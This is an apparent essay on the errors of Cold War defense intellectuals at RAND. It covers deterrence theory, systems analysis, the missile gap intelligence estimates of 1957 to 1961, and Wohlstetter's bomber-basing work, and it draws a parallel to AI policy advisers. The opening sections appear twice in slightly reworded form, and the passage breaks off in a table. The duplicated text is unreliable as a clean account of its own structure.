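# Errors of Cold War defense intellectuals and what they imply for AI policy experts

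## Who the defense intellectuals were and how to judge their record

The defense intellectuals were civilian experts who advised the United States government on nuclear strategy and war between the late 1940s and the 1970s. Most of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, or taught at a university. They were economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists. They studied what to do with nuclear weapons once two hostile countries had them, a problem on which generals had little more experience than they did. Their ideas affected which weapons the United States bought, where it aimed them, and later how it fought in Vietnam. Some of what they told the government turned out to be wrong. Critics also say that parts of their advice made war or an arms build-up more likely.

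The charge matters again because governments now take advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from a new profession of policy experts who, like the defense intellectuals, must judge a rival's secret capabilities and a technology with a short record. Whether the Cold War holds a warning for them depends on what the earlier experts got wrong and how much difference their errors made.

### RAND and the Air Force

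RAND grew out of the Second World War, when British and American commanders asked scientists how best to use new weapons. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes one case from the British air campaign against German submarines in 1941. Coastal Command set its depth charges to explode 100 feet down because submarines spotted the aircraft two minutes ahead on average, which gave them time to dive that far. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues confirmed the average but found that the setting was wrong, because the pilot could no longer tell where a submarine was once it had reached 100 feet. He could hit only the submarines that had seen him late and were about 25 feet down. After Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet, captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

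General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, did not want to lose such people to universities and industry when the war ended, so he pledged $10 million of the $30 million left in his research budget to a new group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Project RAND (short for "research and development") was at work by March 1946. According to *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997), RAND later left Douglas because managers thought that housing the Air Force's privileged adviser would hurt their bids for aircraft contracts, and because researchers felt out of place in a company that made products. RAND became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which gave RAND $1 million to operate on, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps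 Privatize RAND*.

The Air Force remained RAND's main source of funding until 1962. Frank Stanton, a former chairman of RAND, recalled in an interview held by Columbia University that RAND generally discussed its ideas for studies with the Air Force, and that he wanted a separate fund for work that did not interest the Air Force.

RAND's Air Force funding did not determine its conclusions in any simple way. Alain Enthoven, an economist who worked at RAND in the late 1950s, said in a 1980s interview with American Heritage, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, that RAND told the Air Force not to fight the Navy's Polaris because it was a good weapon, even though Polaris, a submarine armed with nuclear missiles, competed for the Air Force's own mission. In 1962, when the Secretary of the Air Force tried to rein RAND in, its president, Frank Collbohm, answered that the only alternative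 was to close it down, and the Air Force gave way.

But Enthoven also said that RAND had to keep its advice confidential in exchange for this freedom. Its staff did not discuss that advice with the press, the Army or the Navy. The staff also shared many views before they arrived. Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* quotes the historian Alex Abella, who wrote that RAND needed no ideological test because its recruits already saw the West as locked in a life-and-death struggle with the Soviet Union. If Air Force patronage biased RAND's work, I would look for the bias in the questions its staff didn't ask and the answers outsiders couldn't check.

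## Who the defense intellectuals were and how to judge their record

The defense intellectuals were civilian experts who advised the United States government on nuclear strategy and war between the late 1940s and the 1970s. Most of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, or taught at a university. They were economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists. They studied what to do with nuclear weapons once two hostile countries had them, a problem on which generals had little more experience than they did. Their ideas affected which weapons the United States bought and where it aimed them, and later how it fought in Vietnam. Some of their advice turned out to be wrong, and critics say parts of it made war, or an arms build-up, more likely.

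The charge matters again because governments now take advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from a young profession of policy experts. Like the defense intellectuals, these experts must judge a rival's secret capabilities and a technology with a short record. The Cold War case may hold a warning for them, depending on what the earlier experts got wrong and how much difference their errors made.

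### RAND and the Air Force

RAND grew out of the Second World War, when British and American commanders asked scientists how best to use new weapons. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes one case from the British air campaign against German submarines in 1941. Coastal Command set its depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a submarine spotted the aircraft two minutes ahead on average and could dive that far in that time. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues found that the average was correct but the setting was wrong, because the pilot could no longer tell where a submarine was once it had reached 100 feet. He could hit only the submarines that had seen him late and were about 25 feet down. After Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet, captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

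General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, did not want to lose such people to universities and industry when the war ended. He pledged $10 million of the $30 million left in his research budget to a new group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. The group, Project RAND (short for "research and development"), was at work by March 1946. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) traces the later break with Douglas to managers who thought that housing the Air Force's privileged adviser would hurt their bids for aircraft contracts, and to researchers who felt out of place in a company that made products. RAND became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948. An interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan guaranteed by the foundation gave RAND $1 million to operate on, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's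 *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*.

The Air Force remained RAND's main funder until 1962. Frank Stanton, a former chairman of RAND, recalled in an interview held by Columbia University that RAND generally discussed its study ideas with the Air Force, and that he wanted a separate fund for work that didn't interest the Air Force.

The Air Force's money did not buy RAND's conclusions in any simple way. Alain Enthoven, an economist who worked at RAND in the late 1950s, gave an example in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, an interview from the 1980s. RAND told the Air Force that the Navy's Polaris, a submarine armed with nuclear missiles that competed for the Air Force's own mission, was a good weapon that the Air Force should not oppose. In 1962, when the Secretary of the Air Force tried to rein RAND in, its president, Frank Collbohm, answered that the only alternative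 was to close it down, and the Air Force gave way.

But Enthoven also said that in return for this freedom, RAND kept its advice confidential, and its staff did not discuss it with the press, the Army or the Navy. Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* quotes Alex Abella, a historian of RAND, who wrote that it needed no ideological test because its recruits already saw the West as engaged in a life-and-death struggle with the Soviet Union. If Air Force patronage biased RAND's work, the effect is more likely to show in which questions the staff never asked and in conclusions that outsiders couldn't check.

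### The members of the group

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), an early book on the atomic bomb and strategy. In December 1951 he and three RAND colleagues began a secret study of the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had yet to build. They laid scale circles of destruction over maps and estimated that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. One megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT. One of the four, Jim Lipp, gave up after three weeks. Brodie concluded that an exchange of such weapons would be "national suicide".

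Albert Wohlstetter led a RAND study of where the Air Force should base its bombers. Hounshell thinks this study probably affected Air Force policy more than any other RAND study of its kind before 1962. Wohlstetter's wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, wrote a famous study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. *The Science of Strategy*, a chapter on the theory of deterrence, raises the possibility that her work contributed to his concern with surprise attack.

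Herman Kahn came from RAND's physics department, where he studied how nuclear explosions affect buildings and people. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he argued that a country could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win it, a view most people found repellent. He also urged heavy spending on civil defence.

*Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006) describes Thomas Schelling as an economist who had negotiated over Marshall Plan aid in Europe and came to see war as an especially violent kind of bargaining. He spent 1958 and 1959 on RAND's senior staff and published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. His theory of coercion later became associated with the bombing of North Vietnam. At Harvard he mentored Daniel Ellsberg, a student who worked at RAND, lectured in 1959 on "The Theory and Practice of Blackmail", and in 1971 gave the press the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam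 War. Enthoven joined RAND in 1956, the year Schelling first became attached to it, and rose furthest in the government.

### Deterrence and the two kinds of strike

Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from acting. For example, the United States could threaten to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet army invaded West Germany.

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's forces before they can be used, for example by hitting bombers on their runways with missiles. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive such an attack and be used to retaliate. A Polaris submarine hidden at sea is part of such a force because an attacker does not know where to aim.

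Much of RAND's best-known advice follows from combining these ideas. If each side keeps its bombers on a few open airfields, whoever attacks first might disarm the other, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike first. That reason disappears if both can retaliate whatever happens. Sent spells out the odd result that protecting missiles protects populations, and that a weapon that can destroy other weapons is more dangerous to peace than one that can only destroy cities. In *Our History*, RAND claims credit for pioneering this concern with "crisis stability" and for helping American bombers become able to survive a surprise attack. This is RAND's account of itself, but Enthoven, who later fought the Air Force over its bombers, described RAND's influence the same way.

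### Systems analysis and game theory

Systems analysis means comparing whole military programmes by cost and effect, with explicit assumptions and numbers. In a September 1961 memorandum, civilian analysts in the Pentagon calculated that the price of 45 more B-52 bombers would buy either 250 Minuteman missiles in protected silos or six Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. The Minuteman was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a nuclear warhead from the United States to the Soviet Union.

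Deciding what to maximise in such a comparison is usually harder than doing the arithmetic. RAND's first big attempt, under the mathematician Edwin Paxson, covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. Paxson's team looked for the most damage per dollar in a single strike on the Soviet Union and arrived at a very large fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type. The team had not accounted for how little material the United States then had for making atomic bombs. Hounshell calls the study a debacle. RAND's staff used the term "specification problem" for the difficulty that somebody has to choose what to maximise and cannot settle that choice by calculation. After a second large study also failed, in 1951, RAND gave up on a general science of air warfare and turned to narrower questions, where it did much better.

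Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Its most famous example, the prisoners' dilemma, fits an arms race. Let each of two governments score the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | The other side stops | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop building** | 3 | 1 |
| **Build** | 4 | 2 |

If the other side stops, a government scores 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If the other side builds, the government scores 2 by building and 1 by stopping. So each government builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each scores 2 when each could have scored 3 if both had stopped.

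The argument depends entirely on the scores. If the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so that a government prefers mutual restraint to getting ahead, building is no longer its best reply to everything the other side might do. Its best choice then depends on whether it trusts the other side to stop. Somebody therefore has to find out what Soviet leaders want, which can't be done with mathematics. People at RAND saw this problem early. The economist Kenneth Arrow remembered his colleague Olaf Helmer asking in 1948 in what sense a country, as opposed to a person, could have preferences of the required kind. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics department, said later that "for our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing."

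Hitch's remark is a reason to doubt the popular picture of strategists working out nuclear policy by equation. Schelling, the most influential of the strategists who used game theory, largely left out the mathematics and used the theory as a source of ideas about threats and promises. In 1961 he ran war games for senior officials at Camp David. According to Sent, he could not get a war started in the games or get either side to seriously consider using nuclear weapons.

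### From Santa Monica to the Pentagon

Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, became secretary of defense in January 1961. According to the official history by the Pentagon's Historical Office, he disliked how the department planned and budgeted when he arrived. Officers planned in terms of missions and weapons, civilians budgeted under headings such as personnel and construction, and nobody could readily say what a given military aim would cost. McNamara made Hitch his comptroller and recruited younger analysts from RAND. Enthoven had already moved to the Defense Department in 1960, according to Sent, and became assistant secretary for systems analysis in 1965.

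The press called these men the "whiz kids", a label it also used for people from outside RAND. Of the five profiled in Time's *The Pentagon's Whiz Kids* in 1962, only Enthoven and Henry Rowen came from RAND. The other three were a weapons physicist, a Harvard economist and a lawyer.

The defense intellectuals had considerable power. Time reported that the young civilians often had more say in Cold War planning than the generals. After the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had twice sent McNamara divided recommendations, Hitch's analysts wrote the memorandum that compared bombers with missiles. They tested each weapon under optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions, and found that the extra $10 billion in the services' plans would destroy very few additional targets. McNamara eventually capped the force at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 630 B-52s and 41 Polaris submarines.

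Many officers resented this. Thomas D. White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, attacked the newcomers in a 1963 magazine article titled "The Defense Intellectuals". Enthoven answered that career officers depend on their superiors and their service, while civilian analysts could ask hard questions because they had no "predetermined position to sell". He had a point about the officers but was too generous to the civilians. They worked for a defense secretary who wanted to move decisions from the services to his own office, and their method helped him do it.

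### Four questions for each case

Hostile and friendly accounts of these men often talk past each other, because one is about whether they were right and the other about whether they did damage. It helps to ask four things separately of any claim they made:

1. Was the claim false?
2. Was it unreasonable on the evidence then available?
3. Did it change what the government did?
4. Did that change make war or an arms build-up more likely?

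A forecast can fail through no fault of the forecaster. In April 1952 Brodie told an audience at the Air War College that the West seemed "destined or doomed" to permanent inferiority in troop numbers in Western Europe. Nearly all his contemporaries agreed. During the 1960s Enthoven compared the men, tanks and guns on each side, instead of counting divisions as the military had, and found rough parity. If his count was right, Brodie's forecast was wrong, but Brodie had no such count available. An adviser who repeated the claim in 1968 without looking at Enthoven's figures would have had less excuse.

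Accurate beliefs can also lead to bad decisions. Coastal Command knew how deep the average submarine dived, but by acting on the average it missed the submarines it could have sunk. Similarly, a nuclear adviser could correctly predict that a rival will build 100 missiles and persuade his government to build 200 in reply. The rival, who would have stopped at 100, might then build 300.

Advisers often recommend what a government has already decided, so their influence on policy needs its own evidence. Brodie and two of his colleagues in the hydrogen bomb study agreed, with hardly any discussion, that the United States had to build the weapon before the Soviet Union did. President Truman had ordered work on it in January 1950, almost two years before their study began, so their reasoning did not launch the programme.

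The two halves of the last question can also have different answers. Kennedy and McNamara sped up production of Polaris and Minuteman, which added to the American arsenal and so to the arms build-up. But these missiles were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than the bombers they partly replaced, and on RAND's own reasoning that lowered the danger of war in a crisis. Harm also doesn't always come through spending. Enthoven thought that exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength had made Americans feel weak, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev noticed and grew more belligerent in 1961. This is plausible, but Enthoven was guessing at what Khrushchev thought and cited no Soviet evidence.

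### Analysts, advisers and politicians

The people involved have three different roles, which the term "the experts" blurs. Intelligence analysts in the CIA and the armed services estimate what an opponent has and what it is likely to do. The agencies' formal joint judgement on a question is called a National Intelligence Estimate. Outside advisers, such as those at RAND, use such estimates to work out what the United States should buy, build or threaten. Elected politicians, who also have to win elections, make the decisions.

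The same false statement can deserve a different verdict depending on who made it, because these people did not all see the same evidence. The standard example is the dispute over the missile gap, the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in ICBMs. President Eisenhower had intelligence from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union that Congress and the public did not have. *The Science of Strategy* concludes that John F. Kennedy was not making the gap up when he campaigned on it in 1960.

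People also moved between the groups. Hitch and Enthoven were outside advisers in the 1950s and officials in the 1960s, when they had far more information and far more responsibility for what followed. Enthoven said he learned at the Pentagon to get his analysts cleared to see the basic intelligence data and have them study it themselves. An adviser with that access can no longer say that he simply accepted the agencies' figures.

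## The missile gap estimates, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs by the early 1960s, more than the United States was then planning to have. In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had four. Outside advisers had relied on the agencies' figures. RAND's strategists mostly inherited the error, but it added to the fear of a Soviet first strike that appears throughout their work.

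The agencies had already overrated Soviet forces once, in the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union seemed to be building a large fleet of long-range bombers until better evidence disproved it, as Bird and Bird recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA. By February 1960 most of the agencies put the fleet at only 135 heavy bombers and expected it to peak at 150 in 1961 and then shrink, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a declassified National Intelligence Estimate. Air Force intelligence still forecast 200 by mid-1963, while Army intelligence forecast 75.

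### The forecasts and the later count

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and within three months the Soviet Union had launched the first two Sputnik satellites. US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate in December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), in which they expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They had previously expected them in 1960 or 1961, according to a CIA briefing from the same week, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

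The table compares this forecast and the ones that followed with a count that CIA analysts made later in the 1960s, when they could study the whole Soviet programme. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, gives that count.

| Estimate | Most agencies, or the CIA | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1958 to mid-1959, 100 about a year later, 500 two or three years later | 500 in 1960 | None before January 1960 |
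| August 1958 | 10 in 1959, 100 in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 | No separate figure | 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 35 in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 | 35, 185, 640 | 4, 4, 91 |
| August 1960 | 150 in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 | 200, 700 | 4, 91 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961, 150–300 in mid-1963 | At least 120, 550 | 4, 91 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time, 75–125 in mid-1963 | About 50, 250 | 4, 91 |

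The agencies counted missiles in 1957 and 1958 but switched by 1960 to counting launchers, the pads from which crews can fire missiles. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA paper *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961).

Secondary accounts differ slightly from these numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann, says the CIA predicted 36 missiles by the end of 1960, whereas the February 1960 estimate gives 35 on launchers by mid-1960. Thielmann also counts two deployed Soviet missiles at the end of 1960, where Parkinson and Potter count four launchers. The counts may differ because only one includes pads at the test range. Thielmann is also the source for the Air Force figure of 500 for 1960. It matches the fastest timetable in the December 1957 estimate,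 which Air Force intelligence had endorsed.

In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, U.S. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy promised the Atlas ICBM for June 1959, Polaris for October 1960 and the Titan ICBM for July 1961. Atlas became operational in September 1959, three months late but four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. In the autumn of 1961, the American force had 185 ICBMs and over 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, according to The American Prospect (1994). The missile figure deserves some caution because it comes from a magazine article and not from a declassified count.

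### What the September 1961 estimate found

RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg told The Real News Network that he once saw a new estimate at the Pentagon that he wasn't cleared to see. He said the number of Soviet ICBMs was "Not 40, not 160, not 1000, but 4." The American Prospect similarly describes a 1961 National Intelligence Estimate that showed only four, all at the Plesetsk site.

In the declassified estimate that ended the missile gap controversy, NIE 11-8/1-61 of 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies put Soviet strength "in the range of 10-25 launchers" (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The low figure allowed for the chance that the Soviets could fire only from a few launchers at the Tyuratam test range and one other complex, perhaps Plesetsk. The high figure allowed for complexes that the agencies had not found. In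 the State Department's fuller text of the estimate, the agencies admitted that they had not confirmed any launchers at Plesetsk. They thought there might be "as few as two" but said that "four or more is also possible".

Four missiles was correct, but the agencies' 1961 estimate did not give that number. Ellsberg may have seen a different paper, or he may have merged the estimate with the later count. His account makes the correction look more accurate than it was. After a year of satellite photographs, the agencies still gave a range whose lower end was more than twice the true number.

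### Counting what the Soviet Union could build

Much of the early error came from the agencies' choice, in December 1957, to estimate how quickly the Soviet Union could produce missiles, finish launch sites and train crews if it tried hard. They defined a first capability as 10 missiles and a substantial one as 500, and called both definitions arbitrary. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the next estimate, kept the numbers in August 1958 and added a footnote that they "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". The agencies also conceded there that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

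An upper limit like this is useful to a government that wants to know the worst case, but it misleads when people repeat it without saying that it is an upper limit. In 1959 McElroy told Congress that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future", which was easy to mistake for a prediction that they would.

People then compared this ceiling on Soviet missiles with a much firmer number, the missiles the United States had already approved. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the gap came from comparing the American force "as then programmed" with the prospective Soviet one. Suppose the United States has approved 100 missiles for 1962 and its analysts think the Soviet Union could build 300 by then. The apparent gap is 200, but the United States could also build more than it has approved, and the Soviet Union may build fewer than it can. A fair comparison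 would use either what both countries plan to build or the most each could build.

In January 1960, McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new one was the first estimate of what the Soviets would probably do. Senators were suspicious. At a closed hearing on 29 January, Lyndon Johnson said he wanted to know why the yardstick had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, replied that his analysts also had more evidence.

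He was right about the evidence. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. Parkinson and Potter write that there had been 15 when the panel met again in August 1959. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not the crash effort the agencies had suspected in 1957.

But forecasts made with the new measure were still wrong. The first estimate of the probable Soviet programme gave 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, which was 35 to 50 times the actual number. To predict what the Soviets would do, the analysts needed to know what Soviet leaders wanted. They didn't know, so they inferred it.

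American intelligence agencies wrongly inferred from continued testing, the best evidence they had, that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities, and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. The SS-6 kept flying partly because it made a good space rocket.

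The analysts also reasoned from what a Soviet planner ought to want. They calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would make severe damage to American bomber bases very likely. They thought that only a crash programme could reach that number, saw no sign of one, and settled on a lower figure. Six months later, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they conceded that such calculations depended too much on their assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals. They had run into RAND's specification problem, this time while choosing a goal on behalf of the Soviet leadership.

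### Boasts, blank areas and the Air Force

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He also said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than the fact that "Americans believed in our power".

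American analysts believed Khrushchev's missile boasts partly because earlier Soviet claims had been true. In December 1957, after both Sputniks had flown, the agencies noted that such Soviet announcements had generally rested on real performance or assured capability. So when the CIA's missile analysts assessed Khrushchev's claims in June 1959, they accepted that mass production had begun. As late as September 1961, Air Force intelligence cited the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" as one reason for thinking the Soviets had about 50 launchers, though a government bluffing with four would have behaved the same way.

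Soviet secrecy left the analysts with little to check these claims against. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and the CIA had few agents there. U-2 spy planes flew only occasionally and could not cover the whole territory. As Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force generals such as Curtis LeMay insisted that many missiles could be in the areas nobody had photographed. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. His main targets included Tyuratam, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where a new missile complex was under construction. Parkinson and Potter think his photographs could have undermined the estimates by showing that the Soviets were moving to a second type of missile.

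The Air Force had reason to estimate high because it ran the bombers and land-based missiles that a large Soviet force would justify. It also kept its evidence to itself. In early 1960 it briefed the other agencies about a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared. An interagency working group then obtained the list and by April had checked about 95 locations. It confirmed one launch site, the Tyuratam test range, and classed four locations as possible sites and none as probable.

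It is harder to show that the Air Force's numbers came from self-interest rather than honest fear. Thielmann, who puts the most emphasis on how the Air Force benefited, says its motives are difficult to establish. In February 1960 its analysts also argued that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be content with deterrence. The other services had interests too, since they competed with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services. For mid-1961, the Army and the Navy forecast 50 launchers and the Air Force forecast 200. The Army and the Navy were much closer to the truth, but their forecast was still more than ten times too high.

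### What Kennedy said and what he knew

John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In October he said on television that the Soviets had made the great breakthrough in missiles and "are going to be ahead of us" in the early 1960s. Dulles had briefed him for more than two hours on 23 July, partly on Soviet missiles, and described the meeting in a letter to Eisenhower. Day refutes the popular story that Kennedy could make his claim only because the Eisenhower administration had kept him uninformed.

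The briefing doesn't prove that Kennedy was lying in October. When he asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him that this was a question for the Defense Department, so Kennedy heard only about the Soviet side, and what he heard was probably alarming. The estimate in force that day was 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and in the next estimate, nine days later, Dulles backed a forecast of 400 by mid-1963. A candidate who took these figures at face value could believe that the Soviets would pull ahead.

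Kennedy's fault was presenting a disputed estimate as certain. The Arms Control Association's article quotes Daniel Horner, who studied the episode, as saying that Kennedy chose the Air Force's numbers over the ones Eisenhower's officials gave him. The agencies disagreed widely that summer, but he told voters flatly that the Soviets were going to be ahead. Day argues that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force as long as nobody had searched the empty parts of Siberia, but that is a weaker defense of how certain he was.

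### Satellites, an explosion and a spy

The correction began in August 1960, less than three weeks after the most divided of the estimates, when a Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. They were blurrier than the U-2's but covered far more ground. A second successful flight in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk.

On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed unusually many flights into the test range beginning the next day, followed by three months without launches. Secret sources later told them of an explosion. When tests resumed in February 1961, the analysts could see that the Soviets had a successor to the SS-6. That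 weakened the assumption that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely.

The third source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed, but he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. When Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's chief missile analysts, read the first of these reports, he realised that the evidence for Soviet deployment "really hadn't been much" after three years of urgent searching.

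Even so, the agencies were slow to lower their estimates. In June 1961 most of them still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, while the Army and Navy now said "a few". That summer satellites photographed several complexes under construction, none of them ready. On 6 September, Cabell sent the White House a CIA paper for the president that called the June figure "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). The Hyland panel, which now included RAND's vice-president, Arthur Raymond, met again and found no more than 25 working launch pads. The formal estimate followed on 21 September, and four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, printed its main conclusion.

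The agencies made their new estimate with good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs most likely. They no longer thought that the other areas probably held hundreds of missiles. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91.

### How reasonable the error was

Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". This is a verdict from inside the CIA, and it fits 1957 better than 1960.

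In December 1957 the analysts knew the Soviets had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since 1953, with few failures, and had put two satellites into orbit. They could not see inside the country, and on this evidence it was sensible to conclude that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs quickly. But even then the intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought proper ICBM flight tests had not begun. A CIA (1958) review paper from the following November described the Soviet ICBM threat up to that point as "largely psychological".

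By the summer of 1960 the excuse was weaker. In the August estimate the agencies admitted that they could not identify any operational launch sites or training of ICBM troops. Inlow had estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen such a workforce. Army intelligence objected that much of the available evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

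The Army had the stronger argument. An analyst might think a large and a small Soviet programme equally likely, and put the chance that he would have spotted a site by now at 60% if the programme is large and 10% if it is small. Finding nothing is then more than twice as likely with a small programme (90%) as with a large one (40%), so he should cut the probability of a large programme from 50% to about 31%. Because U-2 coverage was incomplete, the failure to find sites was weak evidence, but it should still have lowered the estimates. The Air Force held that the search had missed the missiles, and that reasoning would have kept any failed search from counting as evidence against its view.

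British intelligence analysts had very similar raw intelligence and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately, though their estimates of medium-range missiles were poor for most of the period. Their better ICBM estimates suggest that American assumptions, as well as Soviet secrecy, caused part of the American error.

Most RAND strategists could not have made this correction. Ellsberg said that only a handful of people there had clearance for the most secret intelligence, and that he could not tell his colleagues what he had learned. It would be unfair to blame them for not knowing the number, but they could have asked whether a figure was a ceiling or a forecast, and how their advice would change if the true figure were a tenth of it.

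The effect on American weapons is less clear than the error itself. Bird and Bird attribute new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic attack programmes to the Soviet successes of 1957. But the gap can't explain everything that followed. McNamara's cap of 1,000 Minuteman missiles came after September 1961, when the gap officially disappeared. The agencies had by then cut their forecast for mid-1963 to about a hundred Soviet launchers. They declined to forecast later years but wrote that 100 or even 150 new launchers a year would be "feasible".

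## The Gaither report and the fear of a surprise attack

Outside experts turned a forecast of several hundred Soviet missiles into recommendations for what the government should buy by arguing that such missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter had worked out much of this argument at RAND. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel of outsiders, gave President Eisenhower its own version, with a list of measures that would cost $44 billion over five years.

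### Wohlstetter's bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put its overseas bomber bases. The bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) would then have carried out almost any American nuclear attack, and the Air Force planned to send many of them abroad in a war so that they would start closer to their targets. Shorter flights cost less because they need less fuel and fewer tanker aircraft, but Wohlstetter's team also asked how many bombers could still fly after a Soviet attack on the bases. Bases near the Soviet Union were within easy reach of Soviet bombers and would have little warning. In 1954 the team recommended that the bombers stay in the United States and use overseas bases only to refuel.

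ICBMs made bases at home vulnerable too, because a missile could reach them from the Soviet Union in about half an hour. Wohlstetter led a further RAND project on protecting the bombers. According to an essay quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, he went public out of frustration with the Air Force. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) set out the argument, first as a RAND paper and then as an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959.

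He disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides guaranteed peace. In The Defense Post's (2024) summary, he argued that deterrence was not "automatic" and that the United States would have to work continually to maintain it. To retaliate, a country needs a force that it can afford to run in peacetime and that can survive the first attack. Its leaders must then be able to decide and pass on the order. The bombers or missiles must reach the enemy's territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets despite any shelters. A force that fails at any of these steps does not deter, so the number of weapons a country owns before a war is a poor guide to its safety.

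### Fifty bases

Even if this argument is sound, the danger could still be small if the attacker has few missiles. Suppose SAC keeps its bombers on 50 bases and each Soviet missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. If the Soviet Union fires *n* missiles at every base, an average of 50 × 0.5ⁿ bases survive.

| Soviet missiles | How they are spread | Bases left, on average |
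|---|---|---|
| 4 | One each at four bases | 48 |
| 50 | One per base | 25 |
| 100 | Two per base | 12.5 |
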